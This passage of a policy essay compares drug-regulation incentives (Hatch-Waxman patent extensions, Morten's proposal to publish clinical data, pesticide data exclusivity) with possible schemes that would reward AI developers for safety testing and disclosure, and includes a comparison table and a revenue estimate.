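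The ten years of exclusivity apply to the studies, while patent law governs the chemical itself. This right is much narrower than a right in weights, and it could be adapted to open-weight models. Suppose the law required any company selling access to a powerful model to have safety results on file. Quay, the hosting company in the earlier example, could cite Oxbow's tests of Tern and pay a share of their cost. Oxbow would recover some of its safety spending but could not stop Quay from using the weights. Quay would still have to repeat the tests that its own changes might affect, since a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Borrowed data is much more reliable for pesticides, because the active ingredient is the same chemical whoever sells it.

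### Longer patents and the data that stayed secret

Drug companies usually apply for a patent years before they can sell the drug, so testing and review use up part of the patent's term. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets them recover some of that time. The extension equals half the time spent on testing plus all the time the FDA spent on its review, with deductions for the company's delays. It cannot exceed five years or extend the patent more than 14 years past approval. The Act also made it much easier for generic companies to get approval once protection ends.

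Morten reports that the patent office had granted 1,077 extensions by December 2025, mostly for drugs, and that they last a little under three years on average. Gilead's extension for the HIV drug Genvoya and related products kept generics off the market from 2022 to 2025 and brought an estimated $10 billion in extra profit. Morten represented a patients' group that tried to block that extension. Genvoya is an extreme case, but companies' eagerness to apply suggests that extensions are usually worth having.

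In return, the public receives almost no new technical information. The application for Ozempic, the diabetes drug, lists the dates and activities of more than eight years of testing but none of the results. Applicants must disclose "material information", which the patent office defines as information that officials would probably consider important to their decision. Officials don't need trial results to decide whether the patent qualifies and for how long.

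Morten argues that Congress intended something better. Section 104 of the same Act requires the FDA to release a drug's safety and effectiveness data on request, "unless extraordinary circumstances are shown". This duty begins when the FDA approves a generic version or could lawfully approve one, or in certain other cases. Representative Henry Waxman added the section, apparently working with the consumer group Public Citizen. Drug companies objected that foreign competitors would use their data. Senator Orrin Hatch and senior FDA officials then said on the record that the exception would cover nearly every drug. Waxman did not clearly contradict them until both chambers had passed the bill, perhaps because doing so earlier would have lost the bill votes.

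The FDA adopted Hatch's reading and still keeps most of the data secret. Morten thinks the main reason is workload, since the agency received more than 39,000 document requests in 1983 alone. Morten has the better argument about the statute's wording, because an exception for extraordinary circumstances can hardly cover almost every case. It is less clear that Congress offered longer patents in exchange for data. Morten concedes that section 104 does not make disclosure a condition of a patent extension, and proposes making it one now.

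### Morten's condition

Under the proposal, the FDA would publish three kinds of document on the day an extension takes effect. The clinical overview discusses a drug's benefits and risks, and the clinical summary sets out the data. The clinical study reports describe each trial, and would come with the trial's protocol and its plan for analysing the results. A researcher can use the plan to check whether the company later changed what it measured or left something out. Morten cites a 2025 review that found such reports often show smaller benefits and greater harms than journal articles do. This fits Benjamin and colleagues' findings about unpublished trials.

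Companies have already written these documents for the FDA, which has checked them and can severely punish companies that submit false data, so the proposal creates little new paperwork. A company that preferred secrecy could withdraw its application before the extension took effect.

The old worry about foreign competitors has not come true in Canada or the European Union, which already publish the same documents. Morten knows of no company that has used them to win approval in another country. Readers there must promise not to use them that way, much as readers do under FIFRA. Morten adds that the generic-drug regulators in China and India do not rely on such summaries, and that the FDA could watermark its copies. The documents contain little information about individual patients, and the FDA would remove it. Companies could also black out genuine trade secrets, such as a new laboratory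 method.

A company may also lose sales because the documents show that its drug is dangerous or useless. Morten sees this as a reason to publish, and quotes a footnote in *Monsanto* where the Supreme Court distinguished such losses from the loss of an advantage over competitors. Likewise, the disclosure has worked if customers leave Oxbow because Tern failed a safety test, but Oxbow has a legitimate complaint if they leave because a rival used the published details to build a better model.

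Morten answers the constitutional objection by relying on *Monsanto*, since companies would be accepting disclosure in return for a benefit. In earlier work with Amy Kapczynski, Morten wanted the FDA to release data on every approved drug, with or without an extension. In private talks, Morten found that the prospect of a lawsuit could stop the agency from acting, even if the agency was likely to win. Regulators may use a power more readily when the company has agreed to it, and the theory of the patent bargain leaves out this practical argument for an exchange.

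The patent office could try to impose the condition under its existing powers, but Morten considers legislation more realistic. Congress should make publication compulsory and fund the staff, because the FDA has done little with discretionary programmes. One weakness of the proposal is that the patent office takes about three years after a drug's approval to grant an extension, so many patients would already have taken the drug before outsiders saw the evidence. For an AI model, the same delay would take up most of its commercial life.

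### Which of these conditions exist for AI

| | Children's drug studies | Pesticides | Patent term extension | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a regulator control entry to the market? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Who decides what to study? | The FDA, drug by drug | The EPA | The FDA for approval; nobody for the extension | Mostly the developer |
| What is the reward? | Six months without generics | Ten years' exclusive use of the data, then compensation | Up to five more years of patent | No exclusive right |
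| Does someone enforce disclosure? | Yes for labels, no for journals | Yes, through registration | No | Regulators and state attorneys general, under new laws |

The most serious difference is probably that no regulator controls market entry for AI models. A generic manufacturer has to tell the FDA which drug it is copying, because its application relies on that drug's approval. The FDA then makes it wait, so the original company does not have to find the copy, prove where it came from or win an injunction. Someone who hosts a copied model does not have to apply to anyone, so Oxbow would have to do all three.

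Governments have some power over AI releases. American officials held back a few frontier models in 2026, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But these powers target dangerous models, and neither makes a copyist wait for the original developer's protection to expire. AI products that count as medical devices are a partial exception in the United States, since many need the FDA's permission.

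A written request would be easier to imitate. A regulator could specify the exact version of a model, the tasks, the tools it may use and the number of attempts, and grant the reward whatever the result. Developers could not pick a flattering test, and they would have no financial reason to hide a bad score from the registry. The regulator could also ask about a danger nobody had foreseen when the developer registered the model.

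The reward is harder to copy than the request. Six months is worth so much to a drug company because sales often stay high until generics arrive, so the extension protects some of the drug's best months. A model loses customers to newer models even if nobody copies it. If its revenue halves every six months, as in the earlier illustration, the six months after a two-year right expires contain only about 3% of its lifetime revenue. For the small open-weight developer in the earlier example, with its $50 million model, 20% loss to copying and 60% prevention, the extra six months would be worth

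$$\$50\text{ million} \times 0.031 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \approx \$190{,}000$$

Congress overpaid the makers of popular drugs, but an extension of protection at the end of a model's life would usually pay too little to fund much testing. The reward would have to come near the start, when the regulator knows least about the model.

The AI laws now in force at least give officials the job of enforcing disclosure, which the patent office never took on for term extensions. But poor drafting could still weaken them, as it did Section 104, which gave the FDA extra work and an exception broad enough to avoid it, and the data stayed in the files. The redactions that California and New York allow could grow in the same way if regulators lack the staff to question them. Morten's proposal avoids much of this danger because the government already holds the documents and would release them on the day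 the company gets its reward. A weights registry could likewise release test results on the day it grants protection. It could not do this for later incidents, because the developer would already have protection when it reported them.
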